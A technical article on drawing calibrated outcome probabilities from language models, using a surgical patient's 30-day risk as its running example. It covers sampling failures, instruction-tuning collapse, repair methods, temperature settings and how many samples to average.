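The sampling algorithm is the most instructive failure because the method is correct. The model had to write out the cumulative probabilities, pick a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, and give the option whose range contained $u$. For the 70/30 target, that means A if $u$ is below 0.7 and B otherwise. GPT-4o applied this rule correctly in all 200 calls, but it only picked values of $u$ from 0.23 to 0.65, so the answer was always A. On two of the five-option targets, most of its answers didn't match the $u$ it had written down. If $u$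 stayed between 0.23 and 0.65 for the 74-year-old woman, with recovery first on the list, nearly every draw would be "recovered" and none would be death, which needs a $u$ above 0.89.

The list of 20 works because each entry depends on the ones already written, which lets the model keep the proportions right. The entries aren't independent draws. GPT-4o put them in nearly the same order every time, and when the researchers asked for a list of one, the misses went back to 0.30 or more. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found a similar pattern in sequences of 20 coin flips. Most models produced close to the right number of heads but switched between heads and tails too often, and Llama 3 began 97% of its sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads. Asking a model to list the outcomes of 20 patients like this one is therefore asking for a distribution in steps of 5%.

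The 0.03 for stated probabilities also needs careful interpretation, because the prompt gave the model the target. The model only had to copy it, and a program then made 200 draws from the copy. Even with a perfect copy, 200 draws would miss the target by roughly 0.03 through chance alone. The test shows that GPT-4o can repeat a distribution it can't draw from, but it is little evidence of whether the model can work one out.

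### Why tuned models collapse

Training to follow instructions appears to make the problem worse. In each of three model families, the instruction-tuned version missed the stated targets by more than its own base model did:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Base models don't reliably follow bare instructions, so Jang, Kim and Lee showed them three worked examples first.

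The Allen Institute for AI has released copies of its OLMo-2 model from successive stages of training, and the error grew at each stage. The base model's average error was 0.236. It rose to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, raised it to 0.411, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers raised it to 0.442. Each stage started from the one before, so the figures don't show how much any one stage would raise the error on its own. Extra training alone doesn't explain the increase, because a version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens, mostly code, had an average error of 0.168, slightly below its base model's.

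A plausible reason for this is that training rewards the single best answer to each request, so a model does best by giving that answer every time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute more of the effect to the people who rate answers, who tend to prefer familiar, typical text, so models learn to produce it. Rater preference can't be the full explanation if Mistral's public description is right, since it mentions no training on human preferences and the tuned model still collapsed. The pattern itself isn't in much doubt, as *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) had already found that chat models put too much probability on a few of the valid answers.

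Switching to a base model would help only partly. All three base models were off by at least 0.30 on both targets with five unequal options.

### When the model has to work out the probabilities

The doctor wants to know the 74-year-old woman's risk, so the prompt can't state it and the model has to infer it from her description. A survey experiment by Jang, Kim and Lee is closer to this situation. They took 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and knew how real respondents had answered each one on a five-point scale. In one method, they had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 invented people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and counted the replies. In the other, they asked GPT-4o once per question for the distribution of answers in the population.

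The distribution obtained by counting replies differed from the real one by 0.46 on average, compared with 0.22 for the stated distribution. The invented people rarely changed their answers. When the researchers asked the same invented person the same question 50 times, all 50 answers were identical in 57 of 100 cases. Using profiles of people who had actually answered each question didn't reduce the average error, which was 0.48.

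On the 25 questions where the stated distribution was worst, it missed by 0.34, while the counted replies missed by 0.49. Draws therefore don't appear to be the safer choice where the model knows little about a subject.

The two methods differ in more than the form of the answer. In the calls with invented people, the researchers asked a question without telling the model to randomise, so these calls resemble "what will happen to this patient?" more than "choose an outcome at random". They also built up the population person by person, whereas with the other method they asked about it directly. The gap between the methods was smaller when there were fewer options. On eight questions with two options, three small open-weight models had errors of 0.15 to 0.20 when the researchers counted replies and 0.09 to 0.18 when the models stated a distribution. Whether a patient is dead or alive at 30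 days is also a two-option question.

An average miss of 0.22 is also large. The stated distribution put more than a fifth of the probability on the wrong answers, even though the questions were about American public opinion, which people have written about extensively. Asking for the distribution removes the error from random drawing but not any error in the estimate itself.

### Repairs

Zhang and colleagues developed Verbalized Sampling, the best-known fix, to get more varied text from tuned models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates it with a request for five jokes about coffee "and their corresponding probabilities", after which a program draws one of the five. When the prompt already lists the outcomes, the method's first step is the same as asking the model to state a distribution. On the Pew questions, the two approaches had errors of 0.23 and 0.22, a difference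 that could easily be chance.

Even when the goal is variety, the benefit may not come from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or slightly worse than, a prompt that just asked for many answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 87% of the valid answers when it attached probabilities and 93% when it didn't, although under a different prompt it covered more with probabilities.

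*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) tries to give the model some randomness by telling it to write a random string and then "manipulate it to sample from the target distribution". Models usually do this with arithmetic. Suppose the string is "q7Lx". The standard numeric codes (ASCII) for its characters are 113, 55, 76 and 120, which add up to 364, and dividing by 100 leaves a remainder of 64. If remainders of 0 to 63 mean "recovered", 64 to 88 "readmitted" and 89 to 99 "died", the sampled outcome is "readmitted". A real string would be longer, since adding up many characters evens out the model's preference for some of them.

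This can work very well. Misaki and Akiba measured the results with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is also 0 for identical distributions. On a 30/70 choice, the divergence fell from 0.117 to 0.010 for GPT-4o and from 0.070 to 0.0015 for DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length. DeepSeek-R1 did as well as an ordinary random number generator, which scored 0.0019. With nine options, GPT-4o improved from 0.290 to 0.034, while the generator scored 0.014.

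But the method's draws are only as random as the string. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B kept starting its strings with the same characters, "K7mP9xQ2", which biased the results. The paper's remedy is to have the model write two strings and compare them. Misaki and Akiba also warn that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) may get the arithmetic wrong.

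A program can avoid the first problem by putting a fresh random string or number in the prompt. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that powerful models could turn a supplied random seed into a draw from the target distribution, even though they were poor at drawing directly. In Misaki and Akiba's tests, a supplied string also helped, but it helped less than the model's own string when the target distribution was uneven, possibly because the model writes strings that are easy for it to handle.

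Verbalized rejection sampling goes further and leaves the proposal to a program. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, adapted it from a standard statistical technique. For a patient with an 11% risk of death it would go like this:

1. The program flips a fair coin and proposes "died" or "survived".
2. The prompt gives the model the target (11% died), the way the proposal was made (50% each) and the proposal itself, and asks whether to accept it.
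3. A perfect judge accepts "survived" every time and "died" with a probability of 0.11/0.89, or about 12%.
4. If the model rejects the proposal, the program flips again. Among the accepted proposals, 11% are deaths.

This improvement is a little surprising because step 3 still asks the model for a random decision. One reason it helps is that half the proposals now call for a "yes" with certainty, and models draw correctly only when the result is certain. Xiao and colleagues tested every target from 0% to 100% in steps of one point, with 100 calls for each. Llama 3.1 70B missed by 0.20 on average when it drew directly and by 0.06 with rejection sampling, while a perfect sampler would have missed by about 0.03 through chance. Stating the probability of both results instead of only one halved Llama's error in direct draws, from 0.25 to 0.12, though the best wording differed between models. Longer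 reasoning gave no consistent benefit.

These methods require the 11% figure before they can produce a draw. Rejection sampling needs it in the prompt, and in String Seed of Thought the model has to settle on it before dividing up the remainders. Once the figure is available, a user can read the risk directly or, to simulate patients, pass it to an ordinary random number generator, which is exact and takes almost no computation.

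Fine-tuning tries to correct the fault in the model itself. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on requests for one random number from a named mathematical distribution. They compared training on many numbers drawn from the distribution with training the model to match the probability each next token should have, given the digits so far.

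Both kinds of training cut the error on types of distribution that the models had never seen, typically to between a quarter and a half of its original size. Some of the benefit carried over to requests that named no distribution. One test asked for medical exam questions with the correct answer spread evenly over positions A to D. The distance from an even spread fell from 0.28 to 0.18 for Qwen3-14B after the second kind of training and from 0.17 to 0.06 for GPT-OSS-20B. However, GPT-OSS-20B also produced many more questions that the scoring program couldn't read, and most models got worse at arithmetic problems. Baldelli and colleagues recommend an ordinary random number generator whenever the distribution is written down, and fine-tuning when it is only implied and there are too many possible answers to list.

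A patient's three possible outcomes are easy to list. Training a model to draw from distributions it is given doesn't teach it how often 74-year-old women die after a laparotomy.

### Several estimates of one probability

Another method asks the model for five numerical estimates of the same probability instead of one. The model gives each estimate a weight for how likely it is to be right, and the program takes the weighted average. For the 30-day risk of death, the reply might be 5%, 8%, 12%, 20% and 35%, with weights of 0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, which average to about 11%. The weights add to 1, like the probabilities in an outcome distribution, but they apply to possible values of one risk instead of possible outcomes.

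Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, compared this request with one for a single probability, using short descriptions of everyday scenes. The models judged how likely a statement about the scene was, then judged it again in a fresh call that included one more fact, chosen to make the statement more or less likely. Jhang tested 15 combinations of model and settings. The first three show the pattern:

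| Model | Answers of 5% or less, or 95% or more: one estimate | Five estimates | Average shift towards the new fact, in points: one estimate | Five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |

Extreme answers became less common in all 15. The loss of sensitivity to new facts ranged from zero to nearly 14 points, and it was small for the strongest models. For Qwen3-8B, taking only the estimate with the highest weight recovered some of the lost sensitivity, with a shift of about 14 points.

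Nobody knows the true probabilities of these statements, so the study can't show whether the milder answers were better calibrated. The method calls for caution with patients, because many surgical patients have a risk of death below 5%, the high-risk threshold for a laparotomy, and a method that avoids values near zero could put low-risk patients above it. If its estimates also change less after a worrying blood result, it will probably rank patients worse. Five estimates in one reply also can't replace five separate calls to the model.

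### Simulating the description instead of the outcome

*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* uses the model as a simulator, but has it write made-up case descriptions for each possible diagnosis rather than predict a diagnosis from the patient's case. A program then checks which diagnosis produces descriptions that resemble the real patient's. This is a form of approximate Bayesian computation, a family of methods used when simulating data from a hypothesis is easy but calculating the probability of the observed data is hard.

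A second model turns every description into an embedding, a list of numbers placed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A simulated description counts as a match if its distance from the real one is at most some tolerance $\epsilon$. For a diagnosis $y$ and a patient description $x$,

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y) \times P(\text{distance} \le \epsilon \mid y)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the prior, the probability of the diagnosis before anyone reads the description. Suppose 30% of the descriptions written for cancer match, and 10% of those written for a harmless cyst. With equal priors, the probability of cancer is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. If only one patient in ten at this clinic has cancer, it is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.09), or 25%. The full method repeats the comparison with smaller and smaller tolerances.

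The program chooses the diagnosis at random, so the model's tendency to repeat the most likely answer matters much less. On published case reports covering seven conditions, the method had an average ECE of 0.032 across six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three simpler methods, including token probabilities and stated probabilities, had averages from 0.157 to 0.333. The method's uncertainty estimates also separated wrong answers from right ones well, with an AUROC of 0.92, while counting repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.58, barely better than chance. On a set of invented cases of mouth disease, the method usually found the right diagnosis even when the researchers assigned most of the prior probability to a wrong one.

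Much of this may come from the embeddings. A simple classifier using the same embeddings, corrected on a fifth of the cases, was about as well calibrated as the full method (0.015 against 0.017 for one model). The simulation mainly helps when there are no labelled cases to correct with. It takes at least 15 seconds per patient unless a faster version is trained first.

The method also sorts patients by diagnosis, and it is doubtful that it would work for 30-day outcomes. Mouth cancers and cysts have different textbook descriptions, but the notes of a woman who will die on day 20 can look just like those of one who will live. The result would therefore depend heavily on the prior, perhaps the audit's 8.1%, and on small differences in how often each finding occurs. A model that writes typical cases would probably make the patients who die look sicker than they usually are, and the matching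 would then underestimate the risk of moderately ill patients.

### When to ask for a draw

If the aim is a risk and the outcomes can be listed, the request should be for a stated distribution. This would hold even if a model could draw perfectly, because a draw throws information away. Take the five invented answers about the 74-year-old woman, which put her risk of death at 0.08, 0.12, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.10. Let $p$ be the risk that a call would state, and suppose the call makes a perfect random draw from it instead, recorded as 1 for "died" and 0 otherwise. Then

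$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{draw}) = \mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]$$

The stated risks have a variance of about 0.0026, while the draws have a variance of about 0.098. So estimating the model's average answer with the same precision would take nearly 40 times as many draws as stated distributions.

Random draws are useful when someone needs individual simulated patients. A hospital might want to know how often it will need more than six critical care beds in a week, which depends on the combined outcomes of many patients. It makes sense to get a distribution from the model for each patient, correct it if possible, and then pick the outcomes with a random number generator. If the simulation also needs a written account of each patient's stay, the program can include the chosen outcome in the model's prompt.

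Telling the model to randomise is worth trying only when there are too many possible answers to list, as with the full day-by-day course of an illness. In that case, putting a program-generated random string in each prompt is a better start than the instruction alone, and models trained on patient records may be better still. To check first whether a model can draw at random at all, a user can tell it to answer "died" with a probability of 11% and "survived" otherwise, and repeat the prompt in 200 fresh conversations. A model that samples correctly will usually answer "died" between 13 and 31 times. If it never does, the patients it simulates will all survive.

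## Setting the temperature

When a model names a single outcome, changing the temperature changes the estimated risk, because the share of "died" answers depends on the token probabilities. When it writes out a distribution, changing the temperature makes the numbers vary more or less between answers, but their average may hardly change. The safest temperature for single-outcome draws is 1. For stated distributions, 1 is a sensible starting point, but the final choice should depend on tests with real patients, and few such tests exist.

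### Single-outcome draws

Suppose a model has to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the 74-year-old woman will die within 30 days, and gives "yes" a probability of 11% at a temperature of 1. The softmax function turns the scores of the two tokens into odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \exp\left(\frac{z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}}{T}\right)$$

The logarithm of the odds is therefore the gap between the scores divided by $T$. At $T = 1$ the odds are 0.11/0.89, or about 0.124, and their logarithm is −2.09. At $T = 2$ the logarithm halves to −1.05, which gives odds of 0.35 and a probability of 26%. At $T = 0.5$ the logarithm is twice its value at $T = 1$, or −4.18, and the probability falls to 1.5%. For the same patient and model, the apparent risk of death is 17 times as high at $T = 2$ as at $T = 0.5$.

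With three outcomes, the temperature has the same kind of effect. This is what happens to the averages from the five invented answers if they are the token probabilities at $T = 1$:

| Temperature | Recovered | Readmitted | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 64.0% | 25.0% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 49.0% | 30.6% | 20.3% |
| 5 | 39.5% | 32.7% | 27.8% |

At $T = 2$ the estimated risk of death is 20% here, but it was 26% when the only options were "yes" and "no". At $T = 1$ it is 11% in both cases. So at any temperature other than 1, the estimate also depends on how the prompt divides up the outcomes.

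A setting called top-p can distort draws in a similar way. It restricts each draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. If the model assigns "survived" a probability of 97% and top-p is 0.95, "survived" is the only token in the set, and the model can never answer "died". Single-outcome draws therefore require a top-p of 1, which is worth checking because some programs use a lower default.

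The formula for the odds applies when the answer is one token and the model doesn't reason first. After written reasoning, the answer token usually repeats the conclusion already reached, so changing the temperature has little effect on that token. The lowest probability for the answer token in the intensive care experiments with gpt-oss-120b was 0.9998, which would fall only to 0.986 at $T = 2$. Most of the effect comes from the reasoning, where a higher temperature makes unusual arguments more common. There is no simple formula for how this changes the share of "died" answers.

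### Stated distributions

A model writes a risk such as 0.11 as text, so the temperature affects how likely it is to write that number instead of 0.08 or 0.20. The three invented patients below show how this can change the average. For simplicity, the model in these examples picks each number in one step.

| Patient | Risks the model might write (probability at T = 1) | Average at T = 0.5 | Average at T = 1 | Average at T = 2 |
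|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% (0.6), 10% (0.3), 30% (0.1) | 6.5% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| B | 20% (0.6), 10% (0.3), 5% (0.1) | 17.7% | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| C | 10% (0.6), 5% (0.2), 15% (0.2) | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

A higher temperature moves the average towards the numbers the model was less likely to write. For patient A, those are higher than the most likely number. For patient B they are lower, and for patient C they balance out. Real surgical patients may be more like patient A, because a low risk has more room to rise than to fall. If so, a high temperature would tend to overstate the risk of the safest patients.

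The spread between answers also grows with temperature. For patient A, the standard deviation is 4 percentage points at $T = 0.5$, 7 at $T = 1$ and 9 at $T = 2$. A wider spread means it takes more calls to get a stable average.

The model writes a number in pieces, so one unlikely digit can make the whole number badly wrong. In an extreme example, Baldelli and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, at a temperature of 1, for random numbers from a distribution with an average of 1, and one reply was of the order of $10^{31}$. A program can reject a risk above 1, but it can't detect that a 0.91 should have been 0.11. One such error in five answers would raise the average by 16 percentage points.

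### Why 1 is the natural setting for draws

The argument for a temperature of 1 has a mathematical basis. In *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, Trauger and Tewari (2025) considered a model whose next-token probabilities already match the true ones, and found that the best way to choose tokens depends on what counts as a good result.

Cross-entropy is a natural measure of how well the outputs follow the true distribution. It is the average of $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability that the method gave to the actual outcome, and lower is better. Trauger and Tewari proved that plain sampling at $T = 1$ is optimal on this measure for every possible distribution. Any other temperature is optimal only if the true distribution is uniform or if one output is certain.

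Setting a temperature $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Any temperature other than 1 therefore changes the probabilities, unless they are all equal or one of them is 1. If a patient's true risk of death is 11% and the model also assigns it 11%, the cross-entropy is 0.35 at $T = 1$, 0.42 at $T = 2$ and 0.48 at $T = 0.5$. At a temperature of 0, the program always takes the most likely token, so death gets a probability of zero. The cross-entropy is then infinite, because some of these patients die.

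The result reverses if the aim is to give the correct answer as often as possible, because any chance of choosing a less likely answer then lowers the method's accuracy. So advice to use a low temperature for medical questions can be sound for an exam but bad for a risk estimate.

The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are right. If a model has learned that such patients die 30% of the time, sampling at $T = 1$ will reproduce that 30% even if the true rate is different. The assumption is especially doubtful for instruction-tuned models, because their later training optimizes for more than matching the probabilities of ordinary text.

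### Correcting an overconfident model

Instruction-tuned models also tend to collapse onto one answer on exam questions. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) measured this on four sets of multiple-choice questions by directly reading the probabilities that open-weight models from five providers gave to the letters A to D. Many instruction-tuned models put almost all the probability on a single letter, whatever the question, so their confidence hardly distinguished hard questions from easy ones. Mistral's models were an exception.

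Among models that reason before answering, gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral concentrated probability on one answer letter, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options in their reasoning and kept probability spread out. But in the intensive care experiments, Qwen3-14B became almost certain about nearly every patient once it reasoned. The questions and prompts were very different, so a model's behaviour on exam questions may be a poor predictor of its behaviour on patients.

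Raising the temperature seems the obvious remedy for probabilities that are too extreme, and it worked well in one early case. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that Anthropic's model was badly calibrated after training on human preferences, and that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this. At that setting, a probability of 99% becomes 86% because the log odds fall from 4.60 to 1.84.

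They applied one temperature to the probabilities of the answer options. This amounts to a correction fitted to known answers, and it works only if the model is overconfident to a similar degree everywhere. Müller and colleagues found differences between model families, so 2.5, or any other single temperature, is unlikely to suit them all.

GPT-4o shows how large the required correction can be. In the 70/30 test by Jang, Kim and Lee, the score for A was 14.75 higher than the score for B. The unit is the nat, and a gap of 14 nats means odds of $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million to 1. Odds of 7 to 3 correspond to a gap of only $\ln(7/3)$, or 0.847. To shrink 14 nats to 0.847, the temperature has to be

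$$T = \frac{14}{0.847} \approx 16.5$$

and the measured gap of 14.75 would need 17.4. OpenAI's service stops at 2. At that setting the odds are still about 1,600 to 1, so a user would expect one B in 1,600 calls.

The same model would need different temperatures for different target probabilities. For a choice between five options with probabilities from 40% down to 5%, Jang, Kim and Lee calculated that GPT-4o would need a temperature of at least 56. For a choice with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the top two options were 3.75 nats apart, which works out to a temperature of about 7. No finite temperature could produce the 50/50 split between 1 and 5, because their scores differed by 9.21 and an even split requires equal scores.

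### How high the temperature can go

If the service did allow a temperature of 17, the model would almost always reply with a random fragment of text instead of A or B, because the vocabulary contains so many other tokens. If there were 100,000 of them, each with a score 30 nats below that of A, their combined probability at $T = 1$ would be about one in 100 million. At $T = 17$, each would be about a sixth as likely as A, so together they would be roughly 12,000 times as likely as A and B combined.

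This problem doesn't arise when a program reads the scores for a few permitted answers and applies the temperature to those alone. It does arise whenever the model writes freely, and it starts well below 17. Before fine-tuning their 12 models, Baldelli and colleagues tried seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5 on 36 different requests for a random number. The table shows the percentage of replies that contained a valid number, for three of the models:

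| Model | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 95.0 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 91.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.9 | 99.0 | 77.9 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.0 | 62.6 | 24.5 | 2.0 |

At $T = 3$ no model gave a valid number more than 30% of the time, and at $T = 5$ almost no responses were valid. A temperature that is harmless for one model can make another's responses unusable, so a value from someone else's study may not work with a different model.

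A request for a single number is also an easy test, because longer answers give the model more chances to pick a stray token. If the chance is one in 1,000 at each step, a 20-token reply has a 2% chance of containing at least one, but a reply with 1,000 tokens of reasoning has a 63% chance. A stray token won't necessarily spoil the reasoning, but it can turn it in a strange direction. A high temperature is therefore riskier for a model that reasons at length. It may also be unnecessary, since small differences early in the reasoning already make the answers vary.

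Raising the temperature improved accuracy only modestly. Baldelli and colleagues measured how far the valid numbers were from the intended distribution, as a fraction of the width of its central 90%. For Qwen3-14B, this error fell from 0.246 at $T = 1$ to 0.209 at $T = 3$, where most replies were unusable. Fine-tuning reduced it to about 0.1 at $T = 1$. Even when they picked the best temperature for each request after seeing the results, 10 of the 12 models did worse than their fine-tuned versions. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order in which a model ranks tokens, so it can't help a model that ranks the right answers too low.

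Jang, Kim and Lee found a similarly small effect when they varied the temperature on 13 of the questions in their survey experiment with invented people. The total variation distance from the real respondents' answers fell from 0.490 at $T = 0.7$ to 0.479 at $T = 1$, 0.471 at $T = 1.3$ and 0.463 at $T = 1.5$. Changing top-p made even less difference.

Shuffling the answer options and varying the phrasing from call to call worked much better, cutting the distance from 0.481 to 0.375 on the same 13 questions. Random changes to spaces, punctuation and opening words did almost nothing. In a related test on 20 questions, combining shuffling, rephrasing and moving the description of the person within the prompt added about six times as much variation between repeated answers as raising the temperature to 1.5 did.

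These requests were for a single answer, so the result may not hold when a model states a distribution. But shuffling the list of outcomes is easy, and if a model keeps writing the same distribution at $T = 1$, shuffling is probably a better next step than raising the temperature to 2. It also averages out any bias the model has toward the outcome listed first.

### Temperature in a test on hospital patients

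*Exploring Temperature Effects on Large Language Models Across Various Clinical Tasks* (Patel, Timsina and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant medical study, but it tested only temperatures of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. It used records from 1,283 people admitted through the emergency departments of five Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, 62 of whom died in hospital. For each patient, the researchers gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B basic facts about the patient, notes by a nurse and a doctor, and the overall death rate. At each temperature, they asked the models whether the patient would die, as a 0 or a 1 with a confidence from 1 to 10, and for the length of stay and a diagnosis code.

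Accuracy on mortality barely changed with temperature. It was about 90% for Llama 3, 80 to 83% for GPT-4 and 74 to 76% for GPT-3.5. The AUROC was also stable for the two stronger models, but it fell for GPT-3.5:

| Model | T = 0.2 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.6 | T = 0.8 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.713 | 0.733 | 0.735 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.681 | 0.677 | 0.686 | 0.633 | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.755 | 0.744 | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.752 |

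Patel and colleagues conclude that clinical tasks don't necessarily need a low temperature. That seems fair for ranking patients with a reasonably strong model. But with 62 deaths, each AUROC has a margin of error of about ±0.07. The study could easily have missed a small effect, and the decline for GPT-3.5 may be partly chance.

If 62 of 1,283 patients died, as reported, a rule that predicts survival for everyone is right 95% of the time, more often than any of the three models. However, the reported accuracy, precision (the share of predicted deaths that were real) and recall (the share of real deaths that the model predicted) are consistent with each other only if nearly 10% of the scored patients died, about twice the reported rate. Even at that rate, predicting survival for everyone would be as accurate as Llama 3.

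The study's main limitation for the method of averaging repeated answers is that it scored ones and zeros and reported no measure of calibration. Its results therefore can't show whether an average of stated distributions is better calibrated at a temperature of 0.7 or 1.3. Stable accuracy also doesn't mean stable answers for each patient. If a higher temperature makes a model miss three deaths it previously caught and catch three it previously missed, its accuracy is the same, but six patients get different predictions.

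### If the estimate depends on a setting, whose estimate is it?

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) discusses whether language models have credences, or degrees of belief, and whether current methods could measure them. One philosophical objection to reading credences from repeated answers is that the share of "yes" answers depends partly on the temperature, which the user chooses, while any credences a model has presumably lie in its weights, the numbers fixed by training. It is hard to see how a share that the user can change at will could reveal what the model believes.

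Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, because that choice is not arbitrary. Combined with a top-p of 1, it gives answers in the proportions that the model learned. They add that this only removes a distortion, and that someone would still have to explain why those proportions should match the model's credences.

For single-outcome draws, the objection is correct at every temperature except 1, but it is less serious when the answer is one token, because the effect of temperature is then known exactly. A user who sees 26% at $T = 2$ can double the log odds to recover the 11%.

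A temperature of $T = 1$ is the right default for sampling from an instruction-tuned model, but it doesn't guarantee that the share of samples giving an outcome reflects the model's belief about that outcome's probability. The 70/30 test used the recommended $T = 1$, and GPT-4o's answers still didn't match the probability it could state.

The problem is different for stated distributions. Keeling and Street point out that any single stated confidence is partly due to chance, because the model could have written another number. They think a large set of replies is more informative. If a model states its confidence 100 times, mostly between 93% and 97% and most often at 95%, its credence is plausibly about 95%.

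The temperature affects how tightly such replies cluster much more than where they cluster. For patient C in the earlier example, the average was 10% at every setting, so the objection matters little. For patient A, the average went from 6.5% to 11.5%, which would move the patient across a 10% threshold. A user can measure how much the objection matters by running the same patients at two temperatures and comparing the averages.

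Keeling and Street note that calibrated probabilities can be useful whether or not they reflect a credence, so a hospital doesn't need to settle whether the model believes anything. For the hospital, the temperature is part of the method, like the wording of the prompt. The user should fix it in advance, report it, and judge it by how well the resulting risk estimates match patient outcomes.

### Choosing a temperature on held-out patients

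For single-outcome draws, temperature and top-p should both stay at 1. Raising the temperature to make rare outcomes appear more often changes the risk estimate, and fitting a correction afterwards is a cleaner way to deal with overconfidence. For stated distributions, the following procedure is a reasonable way to choose the temperature. It is based on the evidence above but hasn't itself been tested.

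1. Check that the setting works. Some commercial reasoning models run at a fixed temperature and reject any other value. If the service accepts the setting, send one patient's description 20 times at a low temperature and 20 times at 1. If the spread of the answers is the same, the service may be ignoring it. A fixed temperature is no obstacle as long as the answers vary.

2. Set aside patients with known outcomes who played no part in writing the prompt, and divide them into two groups. One is for choosing the temperature and the other for checking the choice.

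3. Run the first group at a few temperatures, such as 0.7, 1 and 1.3, with everything else the same. Use the same number of calls per patient each time, because a higher temperature may look worse only for lack of calls. With 500 patients, three temperatures and ten calls each, this takes 15,000 calls.

4. Count the unusable replies, including those with missing numbers or totals far from 1. Rule out any temperature that produces more than a small percentage of them. Simply discarding bad replies is risky, since they may be more common for patients with long or complicated records, who are often the sickest.

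5. Look at how the average risk changes between temperatures, for the whole group and for low-risk patients separately. A steady rise among low-risk patients suggests that stray high numbers are pulling up the averages.

6. Compare the Brier scores of the averaged risks. If 8.1% of the 500 patients died, there are only about 40 deaths, so small differences will mostly be chance. Keep the temperature at 1 unless another setting is clearly better.

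7. Run the chosen temperature once on the second group, and report that result. The score from the first group will tend to flatter the winner, because part of the reason it won is luck.

The chosen temperature applies to one model and one prompt. Updating either can change the token probabilities and therefore the effect of that temperature, so the user should repeat at least steps 1 and 4 after every update.

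## Deciding how many samples to take and combining them

For stated distributions, a plain average of about ten calls is a sensible start. Repeating the same prompt more times would estimate the model's own average more precisely, but that average may be far from the patient's risk. Extra calls are probably more useful with different wordings or different models, though there is little direct evidence for this on patient outcomes.

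### How precise five answers are

The five invented answers about the 74-year-old woman put her risk of death at 0.08, 0.12, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.10. Their mean is 0.11 and their standard deviation $s$ is 0.057. The standard error measures how far the mean of $n$ answers typically falls from the mean of an unlimited number:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.057}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.025$$

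Five calls therefore give only a rough estimate of the model's long-run average. A 95% confidence interval, accounting for the uncertainty in estimating $s$ from only five answers, runs from about 4% to 18%. This range includes both the 5% threshold for a high-risk laparotomy and a hospital's 10% threshold for critical care.

The table shows how the standard error shrinks, in percentage points. The last column assumes perfect random draws from a risk of 11%.

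| Calls | Stated risks | Single-outcome draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 31.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 3.1 |

Matching the precision of five stated risks would take about 150 single-outcome draws, or 30 times as many calls, since $0.11 \times 0.89 / 0.025^2$ is roughly 150. The ratio was nearly 40 when the five answers counted as everything the model could write. Treating them as a sample gives a slightly larger variance, which lowers the ratio. By the same arithmetic, estimating the risk of rare events from simulated patient timelines takes many timelines, because each one is in effect a single draw.

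Most of the benefit of sampling comes from the first few calls. With $n$ calls, sampling adds $s^2/n$ to the expected squared error, so five calls remove 80% of what a single call would add, and ten remove 90%. Making many more calls for a patient near a threshold would rarely be worth the money. It would take about 130 calls to put two standard errors between an estimate of 11% and a threshold of 10%, and a language model's average is unlikely to be within one point of the true risk anyway.

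### Errors that all the answers share

The standard error says nothing about the distance between the model's average and the truth. Let $r$ be the woman's true risk and $m$ the average that the model would reach after unlimited calls. The expected squared error of an average $\bar p$ of $n$ calls is

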